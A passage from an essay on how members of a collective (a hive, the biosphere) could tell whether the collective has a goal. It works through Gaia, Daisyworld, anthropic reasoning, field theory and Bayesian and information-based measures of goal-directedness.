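A third sign is a detour round an obstacle. William James noted that if someone puts a card between iron filings and a magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there, whereas Romeo finds a way over the wall that separates him from Juliet. A stream also runs round a rock, but only where the ground beside the rock slopes down. A dog will run away from a bone to reach the gate in a long fence that stands between them.

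The Levin Lab FAQ bases the "nano-goals" of bowling balls on the principle of least action. Physicists can calculate an object's path by finding the possible path with, in simple cases, the smallest value of a quantity called the action. Levin regards following such a law as the most basic goal. The same FAQ defines an agent as a system that runs a feedback loop with a setpoint. A marble has no such loop, so on Levin's own terms it has a goal without being an agent. A member who accepts his view can still look for fuel, sensors and detours to find out whether the collective has more of a goal than a marble does.

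### The Gaia hypothesis

The Gaia hypothesis, which the chemist James Lovelock and the microbiologist Lynn Margulis developed in the 1970s, is the best-known claim about a system whose investigators all belong to it. The Earth has stayed habitable for billions of years despite volcanic upheavals, meteorite impacts and a Sun that has brightened by roughly 30 per cent since the planet formed. Lovelock and Margulis proposed that life had kept it habitable, and wrote of "atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere".

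If life regulates the atmosphere, the regulation is done by the biosphere, but saying it is also done *for* the biosphere suggests a purpose. In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) define Gaia as all life together with the non-living processes it interacts with. They defend the more modest hypothesis that the behaviour of this whole, such as temperature regulation, is generally beneficial for life. That could be true even if the biosphere had no goal, just as rain benefits farmers without being aimed at them.

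### How Daisyworld regulates its temperature

Early critics doubted that life could regulate a planet without foresight or planning. Watson and Lovelock (1983) answered them in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* with a model of an imaginary planet, Daisyworld. They called it a parable and warned that they were not trying to model the Earth.

Daisyworld has no clouds and only two kinds of daisy. Black daisies reflect 25 per cent of the sunlight that reaches them, white daisies 75 per cent and bare ground 50 per cent. Let *A* be the planet's average reflectivity and *L* the brightness of its sun, with 1 as a reference level. The planet's temperature *T*, in °C, settles where the sunlight it absorbs equals the heat it radiates into space:

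917 × *L* × (1 − *A*) = σ × (*T* + 273)⁴

Here 917 is the sunlight in watts per square metre when *L* = 1, and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Darker patches of ground absorb more and are warmer. A patch with reflectivity *r* has the temperature

*T*patch = *T* + 20 × (*A* − *r*)

Daisies grow at a rate β that depends on the temperature of their own patch:

β = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − *T*patch)²

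This gives a curve with a peak of 1 at 22.5 °C, which falls to zero at 5 °C and 40 °C. Daisies also need bare ground to spread into, and they die at a rate of 0.3. If *x* is the fraction of the planet that is bare, the area *a* covered by one colour changes at the rate

d*a*/d*t* = *a* × (*x* × β − 0.3)

Suppose the sun is dim, with *L* = 0.8. Without life, the planet would be at 10.6 °C. If someone scatters a few seeds of each colour, the black patches are at 15.6 °C and their daisies grow at a rate of 0.84. The white patches are at 5.6 °C, where the growth rate is only 0.07, so white daisies die faster than they spread. The black daisies spread, which darkens and warms the planet. Soon it is warm enough for white daisies, and the black patches are warmer than the best temperature for growth.

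The areas stop changing when *x* × β = 0.3 for both colours. The daisies compete for the same bare ground, so *x* is the same for both, and their growth rates, β, must be equal too. Black patches are always 20 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 10 °C warmer than white ones. Because the growth curve is symmetrical, two patches 10 °C apart can grow at the same rate only if one is 5 °C below the peak and the other is 5 °C above it. The black patches therefore settle at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C, for any level of sunlight at which both colours survive.

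The equations have these solutions at three levels of sunlight:

| Sunlight (*L*) | Lifeless planet (°C) | Black daisies (% of ground) | White daisies (% of ground) | Planet with daisies (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.6 | 55 | 12 | 24.6 |
| 1.0 | 26.9 | 27 | 40 | 21.8 |
| 1.2 | 40.9 | 10 | 58 | 20.1 |

As the sun brightens from 0.8 to 1.2, the lifeless planet warms by 30 °C, while the planet with daisies cools by 4.5 °C. A simple loop with a positive gain can't produce this cooling, because *d* / (1 + *G*) always has the same sign as *d*. The temperature of each colour's own patches stays constant, so an investigator who measured only the planet's average temperature would have chosen the wrong variable.

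Watson and Lovelock point out that "no physically real reference temperature exists within the system". The growth curve peaks at 22.5°C, where daisies grow fastest, but no daisy does anything in order to reach that temperature. The regulation comes from the peak in the curve. Whether the daisies raise or lower the temperature, they eventually bring it to a point where more daisies would mean slower growth.

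To check this, Watson and Lovelock reversed one of the feedbacks by letting white clouds form over the black daisies, so that they cooled the planet instead of warming it. The white daisies died out, but the black ones still stabilised the temperature. This resembles the test in which an investigator blocks a system's usual means to see whether it finds another, so Daisyworld might seem to have a goal.

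However, Daisyworld resists changes in temperature without defending any particular temperature. Suppose a disease kills all the white daisies when *L* = 1. According to the same equations, the remaining black daisies hold the planet at about 32 °C instead of 22 °C, which is even hotter than the lifeless planet. The temperature is still much steadier than it would be without life, since dimming the sun to *L* = 0.8 lowers it by only about 3 °C. But it settles wherever the surviving daisies happen to balance, whereas a hive whose bees can't fan may carry water instead and return to nearly 35 °C.

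### One planet with no offspring

The molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle recalls that Lovelock's first book on Gaia delighted and infuriated him. He thought Lovelock relied on natural selection to explain Gaia's self-regulation but misunderstood how selection works, and said so in a 1981 review. Natural selection normally needs a population whose members reproduce, but the biosphere has no rivals or offspring.

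Richard Dawkins made a similar objection in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). He argued that selection could produce a self-regulating planet only if there were many rival planets and the successful ones spread copies of their life to new planets. He also argued that if some bacteria on a single planet used resources to make a gas that kept the climate mild, others could benefit without making it and would soon outnumber them.

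In 1989 the Earth scientist James Kirchner objected that people used the name "Gaia" for several hypotheses. He argued that the weaker ones, that life affects its environment and that the two evolve together, were true but not new. The stronger ones, that life regulates the environment for its own purposes or optimizes it, were too vague to test. Kirchner also stressed that living things can amplify a change. For example, when soil warms, its microbes release more carbon dioxide, which adds to the warming.

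Daisyworld answers the freeloader objection because no daisy sacrifices anything. Black daisies spread on a cold planet because black patches are warmer, and they warm the planet as a side effect. But Lenton, Daines and colleagues (2018), in *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales*, concede that this is a special case in which the traits that help an individual also happen to stabilise the planet. Doolittle called the regulation in Daisyworld "baked in", and the model doesn't explain why real organisms would have such traits.

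Arthur and Wilkinson reply that later models don't have this fault, and give the Flask model of Hywel Williams and Timothy Lenton as an example. It simulates microbes that feed, reproduce and mutate in a container of nutrients. One microbe's waste is a possible food for another, so mutants that can eat it do well. Eventually the community recycles its nutrients in closed loops, though no rule in the program requires it to. In a version with many linked flasks, communities that improve their own surroundings grow denser and spread into neighbouring flasks.

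This only works if conditions differ from place to place. Lenton and colleagues acknowledge that a gas that mixes throughout the atmosphere affects the organisms that produce it no more than it affects their rivals, and that its effects may come long after those organisms are dead. Any explanation involving such a gas has to treat the whole world as a single flask.

### Stability through repeated failure

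Their answer is "sequential selection", an idea that goes back to a machine the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby built in the 1940s. Ashby's homeostat had four connected units made from wartime bomb-navigation devices. Whenever one of four variables left a set range, the machine kept rewiring itself at random until it found an arrangement that held all four within range.

Lenton and colleagues suggest that the Earth may have gone through something similar. A new form of life changes the environment, and a bad enough change causes a catastrophe, such as a "snowball Earth" in which ice covers almost the whole planet. The survivors, perhaps around hot springs, then start again with different results. Arrangements that destabilise the climate soon end, while those that stabilise it last until a new form of life or an outside shock disrupts them.

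Suppose, with invented figures, that one arrangement in ten is stable, and that stable arrangements last 1,000 million years and unstable ones 10 million. Ten successive arrangements would then last a total of 1,000 + 9 × 10 = 1,090 million years on average, and the planet would spend 1,000 / 1,090, or 92 per cent, of that time in a stable one. A visitor who arrived at a random moment would probably find a well-regulated planet, even though nine out of ten arrangements were unstable.

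Sequential selection therefore explains stability without a population of planets. Like the survival of steady firms, it can't refine what it finds, because it stops at the first arrangement that works. It also doesn't require a goal. Ashby's homeostat had a set range that determined when it rewired itself and when it stopped, so one could fairly say it was searching for something. The Earth has no such range. If the oceans freeze, life dies back because of the cold, whether or not anything registers the freezing as a failure.

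Doolittle has become more sympathetic to Gaia. He still holds that the biosphere doesn't reproduce, but in *Darwinizing Gaia* he proposes extending natural selection to include things that merely last longer than others. One way to apply this to a single Earth is to treat its chemical cycles as the competitors. Lenton and colleagues describe how different versions of the nitrogen cycle could compete for a limited supply of nitrogen, with the more durable version winning. *Survival of the Systems*, a later review by Lenton, Kohler and colleagues, extends selection by persistence to ecosystems and societies.

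Arthur and Wilkinson think persistence is important but see no reason to call it Darwinian. They warn that it comes close to a truism, since whatever survives must have had properties that allowed it to survive. Persistence becomes a real explanation when the survivors also change. A biosphere that has lasted a billion years has had more time to acquire another stabilising process, which may help it last even longer.

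These replies show that a planet could regulate itself. In *On Gaia* (2013), the oceanographer Toby Tyrrell assessed the evidence on whether the Earth has done so. He agreed that life has transformed the atmosphere and oceans, but he found that the environment was neither very stable nor especially favourable to life. The climate has swung between greenhouse periods and ice ages, and much of the ocean's life is short of usable nitrogen even though nitrogen gas makes up most of the air. Tyrrell concluded that life and the environment affect each other, but that life has no general tendency to keep conditions good. His findings are strong evidence against a biosphere that optimises conditions for life, but weaker evidence against one that corrects only the worst extremes, because a feedback loop with low gain would also allow large swings.

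### Why survivors see a stable past

The biosphere has at least stayed habitable, but this may not need a special explanation, because people could not have found anything else. If the oceans had boiled away two billion years ago, nobody would be here to study the rocks. In the same way, a bee shouldn't read much into the fact that its colony has never frozen to death, since it wouldn't be alive to notice if the colony had.

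Suppose life has begun on a million planets. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of staying habitable for four billion years if life doesn't regulate planets, and a 1 in 2 chance if it does. An astronomer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that life regulates planets. She picks one planet at random and finds that it has stayed habitable. This is 500 times as likely if life regulates planets as if it doesn't, so her odds rise from 1:9 to 500:9, which is a probability of about 98 per cent.

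The inhabitants of such a planet can't reason in the same way. If life regulates planets, about 500,000 planets will have a long habitable past, and if it doesn't, about 1,000 will. In both cases, every inhabitant who checks their planet's history will find that it stayed habitable. Since the finding is equally likely either way, someone who began 10 per cent confident that life regulates planets should remain so.

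Some philosophers disagree and think the inhabitants should favour regulation because it would give 500 times as many planets a chance of producing them. The argument also changes if the inhabitants already know that a tenth of planets regulate themselves. Then 50,000 regulated planets would survive and 900 others would survive by luck, so any given inhabitant would very probably live on a regulated planet. But this assumes that some planets regulate themselves, which is what the members of a single biosphere are trying to find out.

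A system can also survive through a combination of luck and weak regulation. In a simulation published in 2020, Tyrrell gave 100,000 imaginary planets random climate feedbacks and ran each 100 times with different shocks. About 9 per cent stayed habitable for three billion years at least once, but nearly all of these failed on most of their other runs. So a planet's survival on one run didn't show that its feedbacks would keep it habitable on the next.

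Lenton and colleagues accept that the observer effect applies to Gaia. The Earth had to gain enough oxygen to support large brains before anyone could wonder about its history. They suggest that most rocky planets like the Earth might settle into very different conditions. They also think a biosphere probably needs some stabilising feedbacks before complex life can evolve. If so, people could expect to find a few such feedbacks on Earth, but couldn't infer from this that biospheres in general have them.

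Members can learn more from details that their survival didn't depend on. Humans could exist whether the climate took five years or fifty to recover from a volcanic eruption, so the speed of the recovery is ordinary evidence. So is a temperature that stays within 2 °C when life could have survived a change of 20 °C, and so is the response to any disturbance that hasn't happened yet. A bee can learn much more from how her colony responds to a heater tomorrow than from the fact that it survived the winter.

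### Steering by a larger structure

A member may also notice that something steers it and wonder whether that thing has a goal. Babcock and McShea (2023) argue in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* that a goal-directed thing always moves or changes within a larger physical structure that guides it, which they call a field. A sea turtle, for example, uses the Earth's magnetic field to find the beach where it hatched. It can start from many places and wander off its route because the field guides it back.

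Babcock and McShea's favourite example in *Agency as Internal Control* is a dung beetle. The beetle makes a ball of dung and rolls it away from the pile, where other beetles might steal it. It stays on course over stones, through grass and even across an experimenter's hand. Some beetles steer by the pattern of polarised light in the sky (light whose waves vibrate mainly in one direction), and others use the Milky Way at night. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles lost their way.

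Babcock and McShea argue that nothing inside the beetle could keep it on course by itself. If its brain held only a fixed series of leg movements, the first bump could send it off course for good. It needs something outside itself that looks the same wherever it goes, such as the sky. The sky can guide the beetle without intending anything. They compare this with older theories that explained goals by a god at the top of the hierarchy, and they see no need for one.

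A field can even consist of things with goals of their own and still not aim at the result. In the Arctic summer, mosquitoes may take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from a single caribou, and herds move towards places with fewer mosquitoes. Babcock and McShea count the mosquito population as a field that guides the migration. Each mosquito seeks blood, and none of them gains from driving its food away. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) also lists markets and advertising among the fields that guide people. A shopper who follows prices therefore has no more reason than the caribou to think that someone or something wants her to end up where she does.

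A member that finds itself steered can infer that something larger carries information about direction, but not that the larger thing has a goal. To learn more, it can check whether the steering changes when it goes off course. If the wind blows a beetle off course while it is steering by the sky, the sky doesn't change and the beetle makes the whole correction. But if a bee starts to overheat the brood and her neighbours push her off the comb, her surroundings are responding to what she does.

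Cells in an embryo are a harder case because they produce the gradient that guides them. Each cell releases small amounts of certain molecules, which together form the gradient across the tissue, so a correction could involve the whole tissue. To find out, an experimenter would have to disturb the gradient and see whether the cells restored it.

Babcock and McShea distinguish having a goal from being an agent. They call a system an agent to the extent that the fields guiding it lie inside it. Two swimmers may both move steadily away from the shore, one directed by a rip current and the other by her own wish to escape some noisy children. A field outside a bee may lie inside her colony, so the colony could be directing itself when that field steers the bee. But Babcock and McShea also count a hurricane as an agent to some degree, since its rotation shapes its eye. Finding the field inside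 the collective therefore doesn't show that the collective works towards anything.

In *Living systems are targeted*, García-Valdecasas (2025) objects that field theory finds goals in too many physical processes. He distinguishes "terminal" processes, which run down towards greater disorder, from "targeted" ones, which use that tendency to keep a system away from equilibrium. A rock falling down a well is terminal, while a living cell is targeted. Babcock and McShea accept that their theory covers the falling rock and the ball in a bowl, but they say both are only minimally goal-directed. They add that the concept of a field is no broader than that of a mechanism, which scientists use without complaint.

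That reply is a fair defence of the word, but it doesn't help a member tell a hive from a falling rock. The beetle example also has a problem. Two beetles can leave the same pile in opposite directions under the same sky, so the light can't determine where each one goes. Like a compass, the light lets a beetle hold a course, but the course depends on the beetle, whose brain takes a kind of snapshot of the sky, according to research that Babcock and McShea cite. The head shields show that a beetle needs the light to navigate, but not that its goal comes from the light.

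### A checklist of rival explanations

Before a member concludes that its collective has a goal, it should look for an observation that would be hard to explain in any simpler way. This is much easier in a hive than in a biosphere, because a beekeeper can starve, deceive and obstruct a colony within a week, while the members of a biosphere mostly have to wait for natural disturbances such as an eruption or an ice age.

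| Rival explanation | Example | What tells against it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical equilibrium | A marble in a bowl, a chemical mixture | The correction stops when the energy supply runs out, responds to a false reading, or includes a detour that first leads away from the goal |
| Bulk or insulation | An empty nest that cools slowly | The variable moves less than it would, over the same time, in the same structure without its members |
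| Side effects that balance | Daisyworld | The system returns to the same value after losing one of the processes that balanced |
| Survival by luck | A planet that happened to stay habitable | The system corrects new disturbances, including ones too small to threaten its members |
| Steering by the surroundings | A beetle under the sky | The steering changes when a member strays, in a way that brings it back |
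| An outside controller | A beekeeper with a heater | The correction continues after the outsider leaves |
| Members' separate goals | A crowd leaving a theatre | The correction continues when members no longer gain from it |

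## Comparing predictions made with and without a goal

A detour, or a response to a false reading, can rule out a rival explanation at once. More often a member will have a mixed record, in which the collective usually ends up in a certain state but sometimes doesn't. She can still learn from it. She works out how probable the record would be if the collective had the goal of reaching that state, and how probable it would be under the best goal-free model she can find, then checks which probability is higher.

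### The intentional stance

Someone who wants to predict a chess computer's next move can take one of three stances. From the physical stance, she calculates what every electron will do. From the design stance, she works through the program. From the intentional stance, she assumes that the computer wants to win, looks for its best move and expects the computer to play it. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that the intentional stance can pick out a pattern that is really there, which makes it more than a convenience.

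Dennett counts a pattern as real if the data can be compressed, that is, if some description of the data is shorter than a full copy, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He printed six frames of 900 dots, in bars of ten black dots and ten white, and added random errors, many more in some frames than in others. Sending a full copy of a frame, dot by dot, takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, the sender can describe the bars and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any dot, so the list takes about 90 bits. With a quarter of the dots wrong, even the best code needs about 730 bits, and with half of them wrong, no code is shorter than the full copy.

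He extends this to goals with the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by simple rules. A large enough arrangement of squares could work as a computer and play chess. Anyone could predict it perfectly by applying the rules to trillions of squares over hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realised that it was playing chess could instead look for White's best move and predict that. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray patterns moving across the grid might damage it, but she would do far less work.

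How much work a predictor saves by assuming a goal seems to depend on the predictor. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that an alien able to calculate every physical cause would have no use for goals, which suggests that they are only a shortcut for slower minds. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Dennett replied that the alien would still miss something real. In his example, a stockbroker orders shares by telephone. The alien could predict each movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords, but it wouldn't notice that quite different movements could have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

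This is a good reply. It also helps with the worry that a bee who can't detect her colony's goal is in the same position as a bee whose colony has none. If a shorter description of the colony's behaviour exists, the first bee has missed it, just as a person can miss the bars in a frame written out as a string of digits.

A pattern can compress the data without being a goal. The flask of molecules that settles at nine B's for every A, for example, has a very short description. Several patterns can also be real at once. Dennett imagines two gamblers who bet on the next dot, one using a simple pattern with many errors and the other a complicated pattern with few. Both get rich, and he sees no need to call either wrong. A member therefore has to compare the goal with particular rival patterns.

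### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by rules that link its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by a goal and the assumption that it usually takes the best action for that goal. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it's cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A falling stone is better described as a device, because a wish to reach the ground wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola.

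Let *A* be the average probability that the possible agents give to the observed actions, and *D* the average probability that the possible devices give to them. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Their test case was a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wants one of the balloons and makes a mistake with some unknown probability. Averaged over every error rate from 0 to 1, the probability of *T* moves, of which *k* are the best for a given balloon, is

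1 / [(*T* + 1) × C(*T*, *k*)] × (1/3)^(*T* − *k*)

where C(*T*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* moves out of *T*, and the factor of 1/3 is there because each mistake could be any of three moves. (This assumes only one best move at each step.) A device chooses its move from what is in front of it and what it did last.

Suppose the triangle takes ten steps to the right along an open corridor, towards the only balloon in that direction. All ten moves are best for reaching that balloon, so the probability of the path given that goal is 1/11. The balloon is one of four possible goals, so *A* is about 1/44. The device faces the same circumstances ten times and always moves right. The probability of this, averaged over all the rules it might have had, is 3! × 10! / 13! = 1/286. The agents are therefore 6.5 times as likely as the device to produce the path, and the probability of an agent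 rises from 50 to 87 per cent.

Orseau and colleagues tested longer paths. Each score in the table is the negative natural logarithm of a probability, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Almost 0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Almost 0 |
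| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Almost 1 |
| Set off for one balloon, then went to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Almost 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The triangle that switched goals is classified as an agent only because the calculation allows goals to change. If the goal had to stay fixed, the agent description would score 92.1, which is worse than the device description. Similarly, a member who assumes that a colony has one fixed target could wrongly conclude that the colony has no goal when its target changes with the season.

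The random triangle gets a 92 per cent probability of being a device, although it followed no rule. The calculation only compares the two descriptions and doesn't check whether either predicts the moves well. Giving each of the four moves a probability of a quarter would produce a log loss of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is lower than the loss for either description. A member should therefore include pure chance as a third description.

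The observer also has to decide what counts as a device. If every computer program counts, then some devices store a goal and work out the best way to reach it, so a device can imitate any agent with a program that is somewhat longer, by a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for computing time as well, but they accept that the final probability is subjective, and an observer who sets a larger penalty will find more agents. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that the method had been tried only on small grids. They attempted a related approach in more complex settings, using the system's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

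### A measure of goal-directedness

Instead of choosing between two kinds of system, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. They begin with a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a score. For every level of success the system could have, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the goal and how well the system pursues it. In a single decision, the model gives an action *a* the probability

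*p*(*a*) = exp(β × *U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β × *U*(*b*))

where the sum runs over all *n* available actions *b*. The number β measures reliability. At zero the system acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more often. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, uses whichever β predicts best:

MEG = average of ln *p*(*a*) − ln(1/*n*)

For a series of decisions, one adds up the terms.

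In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Cheese scores +1 and no cheese −1. The best β is ln 2, which gives the move towards the cheese a probability of 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for a coin toss, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids it scores the same, because failing that consistently isn't chance either. A system scores zero for anything it can't affect, so a colony scores zero for making the sun rise.

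MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated walker that had to reach a goal on a 4-by-10 grid without falling off a cliff, while a wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. When the goal was one square, the best possible walker scored 37.8. When the goal was three squares, the score fell to 16.8, because a larger goal is easier to reach by accident. They then had a neural network search for the utility function that best predicted the walker's moves, and the scores it found stayed between 32 and 35 for every size of goal. The walker always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its moves better.

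Walkers that sometimes moved at random gave a more worrying result. When 10 per cent of moves were random, the real goal scored 2.4 and the goal that the network found scored 26.1. The network's goal, which nobody had given the walker, predicted its behaviour much better than the real one. One likely reason is that the model gives serious mistakes a lower probability than minor ones, whereas the walker's random moves could take it over the cliff as easily as anywhere else. A goal can therefore get a high score, showing that behaviour is far from random, without being the system's real goal.

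The measure also can't show whether a goal is final or only a means to another goal. Suppose that heating affects the survival of a colony's brood only through the brood's temperature. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in cases like this the colony must score at least as high for temperature as for survival, even if survival is its only final goal. A member can therefore look for goals among the immediate effects of a collective's behaviour, without following the consequences for years.

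### Choosing a frame of reference

The score depends heavily on which variables the observer includes. If she includes the system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing what it does. If she leaves out the variable that the system controls, the score may be close to zero. MacDermott and colleagues therefore don't treat a low score as evidence that the system has no goal.

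Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measure can avoid such choices. On the definition they use, an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to its circumstances. Applying each condition requires the observer to make a choice that the system's own properties don't determine. A blind man's stick may count as part of him or part of his surroundings. A bird's wingbeat may originate in the bird under one choice of causal variables and outside it under another. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could count as having 20 °C as its goal. A fixed rule is adaptive if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change.

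Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. Even if they are right, agency needn't be a matter of taste. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and anyone who picks one of these frames can measure her speed in it. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict. By that standard the broken thermostat has no goal, since assuming that it wants 20 °C doesn't let us predict anything we couldn't predict from knowing that it always sets 20 °C.

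A member can keep the results from influencing her choices by setting up the comparison before she sees them. For a hive, she would write down whether the comb and the absent foragers are part of the colony, which variables she will measure, and which goal-free model she will use. She can then repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices. If the colony seems to have a goal only when she excludes the foragers, that result depends on how she defined the colony.

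### Eight times out of ten

Suppose a bee investigates ten altered situations, such as a cold draught, a hot day or a blocked entrance. Let X be the state in which the brood is within half a degree of 35 °C an hour later. The colony reaches X in eight of the ten situations. If the colony has the goal of reaching X, she expects it to succeed with probability 0.9 each time. Her model without a goal, perhaps based on how an empty nest warms and cools, gives X a probability of 0.5 each time.

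Each success is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely with the goal as without it, and each failure is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 times as likely. If the situations are independent, she can multiply these numbers to get the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the whole record favours the goal:

1.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 4.4

Suppose she began with a probability of 0.10 that the colony has this goal, or odds of 1 to 9, after considering where such a goal could have come from. The record of eight successes out of ten raises the odds to 4.4 to 9, a probability of about 0.33, so the colony still probably doesn't have the goal.

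The result is weaker still if she had no particular goal in mind beforehand. Suppose that the 0.10 covers 20 equally likely goals, and that the other 19 predict X with probability 0.5, as the goal-free model does. Each of those has a ratio of 1, so the ratio for "the colony has one of these goals" is the average,

(4.4 + 19 × 1) / 20 ≈ 1.2

and the probability rises only from 0.10 to about 0.12. Of this, about 0.02 belongs to the goal of reaching X. The rest belongs to goals that the record did nothing to support.

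More evidence can overcome this handicap. The next table assumes that the colony goes on reaching X in eight situations out of ten.

| Situations | Times it reached X | Likelihood ratio for reaching X | Probability of a goal, if she named it in advance | Probability of a goal, if it was one of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 4.4 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 16 | 19 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 24 | 86 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
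| 40 | 32 | 378 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

The choice of goal-free model matters as much as the number of trials. If a better goal-free model, one that allowed for the insulation of a full nest, predicted X with probability 0.8, the ratio for the first ten situations would be 0.64. The same eight successes would be weak evidence against the goal. A member who finds evidence for a goal everywhere may be comparing the goal with poor goal-free models.

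The bee has also assumed that she knows how reliably the colony would pursue its goal. If she doesn't know, she can average over every success rate from 0 to 1, as Orseau and colleagues do. The probability of any particular record with eight successes is then 1 / (11 × 45) = 1/495, compared with 1/1,024 for the goal-free model. The ratio drops from 4.4 to 2.1 because the averaged model would have fitted almost any result, so the one she sees supports it less. The final probability is 0.19.

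### Goals that fit the same behaviour

Even strong evidence that a collective has some goal may leave open which one. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out what a system is pursuing from what it does. It represents a goal as a reward, a number for each state that the system can be in. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out to describe every reward for which a given way of behaving would be the best possible. An action *a* is best if it leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action *b* leads to:

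Σ *P*(*s*′ | *a*) × *V*(*s*′) ≥ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *b*) × *V*(*s*′)

Here *P*(*s*′ | *a*) is the chance that the action leads to state *s*′, and *V*(*s*′) is the total reward the system can expect from there on. If the reward is zero everywhere, so is *V*, and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which every action satisfies. The behavior of a rock, a colony or a crowd is therefore optimal for this reward.

This empty goal, not caring what happens, doesn't distort a comparison of forecasts. A system with that goal could do anything, so the goal predicts no better than chance. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), which uses causal models to study when a group counts as one agent, excludes the empty goal by definition. Under its definition, something is a non-trivial agent only if its way of choosing actions would change in some other circumstances. A heater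 on a timer would fail this requirement because it runs for the same hour whatever happens.

A goal can also be too specific. Suppose the colony's goal was to reach X in exactly the eight situations where it did and to miss it in the other two. The record then had a probability of 1, which is 1,024 times its probability under the goal-free model. But ten situations can turn out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so there were 1,024 possible goals of this kind, and before the test the bee should have given each one only 1/1,024 of the probability she gave to the whole group. The two factors cancel, so the record doesn't support the idea that the colony has a goal of this kind. The bee would go wrong only if she made up the goal after seeing the record and ignored the 1,023 others she would have been equally willing to make up.

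### Telling goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that choosing the simplest account of a system's behaviour fails to pick out the right goal when the system may make mistakes. They divide any account of behaviour into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into action and includes all the system's biases and errors. Behaviour reveals only the combination of the two, just as knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 doesn't tell you whether they are 3 and 4, 1 and 12, or −3 and −4.

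Applied to a hive, their argument gives several accounts that all predict exactly the same behaviour:

- The colony wants the brood at 35 °C and is fairly good at keeping it there.
- The colony wants nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- The colony wants, at each moment, to do precisely what it is doing, and always succeeds.
- The colony wants the brood to be as far from 35 °C as possible, and gets everything backwards.

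Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running any account shows what the colony does, and a few more lines of code turn that behaviour into a reward for "doing precisely what it is doing", or into a planner that ignores its reward. These odd accounts are therefore never much longer than the shortest account. The backwards account differs from the sensible one by only two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner.

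The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one that expresses the sensible account in a single symbol. The paper also argues, but doesn't prove, that for human beings the sensible account is much longer than the odd ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. It assumes an observer who already knows what the system would do in every situation, so further watching can't help. The paper argues that people can tell what others want because they share assumptions about what a reasonable person wants, which they didn't learn from behaviour alone.

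Some of this matters less to a member asking whether the colony has a goal. If a goal is a state that a system works towards and returns to after disturbances, the colony's goal is 35 °C even on the backwards account. But it is still hard to say which part of the behaviour is error. With a loop gain of 9, a cold spell that would cool the brood by 5 °C leaves it at 34.5 °C. We could say that the colony aims at 35 °C and falls half a degree short, or that its target drops by 0.1 °C for every degree the cold would have cooled the brood, and that it hits this target exactly. Both accounts predict the same temperatures in every cold spell and heatwave, so we can't use temperature records to decide between them.

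### What new situations can settle

New situations help when the candidate goals lead to different predictions. In that cold spell, the colony would settle at 34.5 °C if it had a target of 35 °C and a loop gain of 9, but also if it had a fixed target of 34.5 °C and corrected every error completely. In a spell twice as severe, it would settle at 34.0 °C in the first case and 34.5 °C in the second.

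More records of the same kind don't have this effect. Suppose a beekeeper has three ideas about what a colony is trying to do, and considers how the colony would respond on a cold night.

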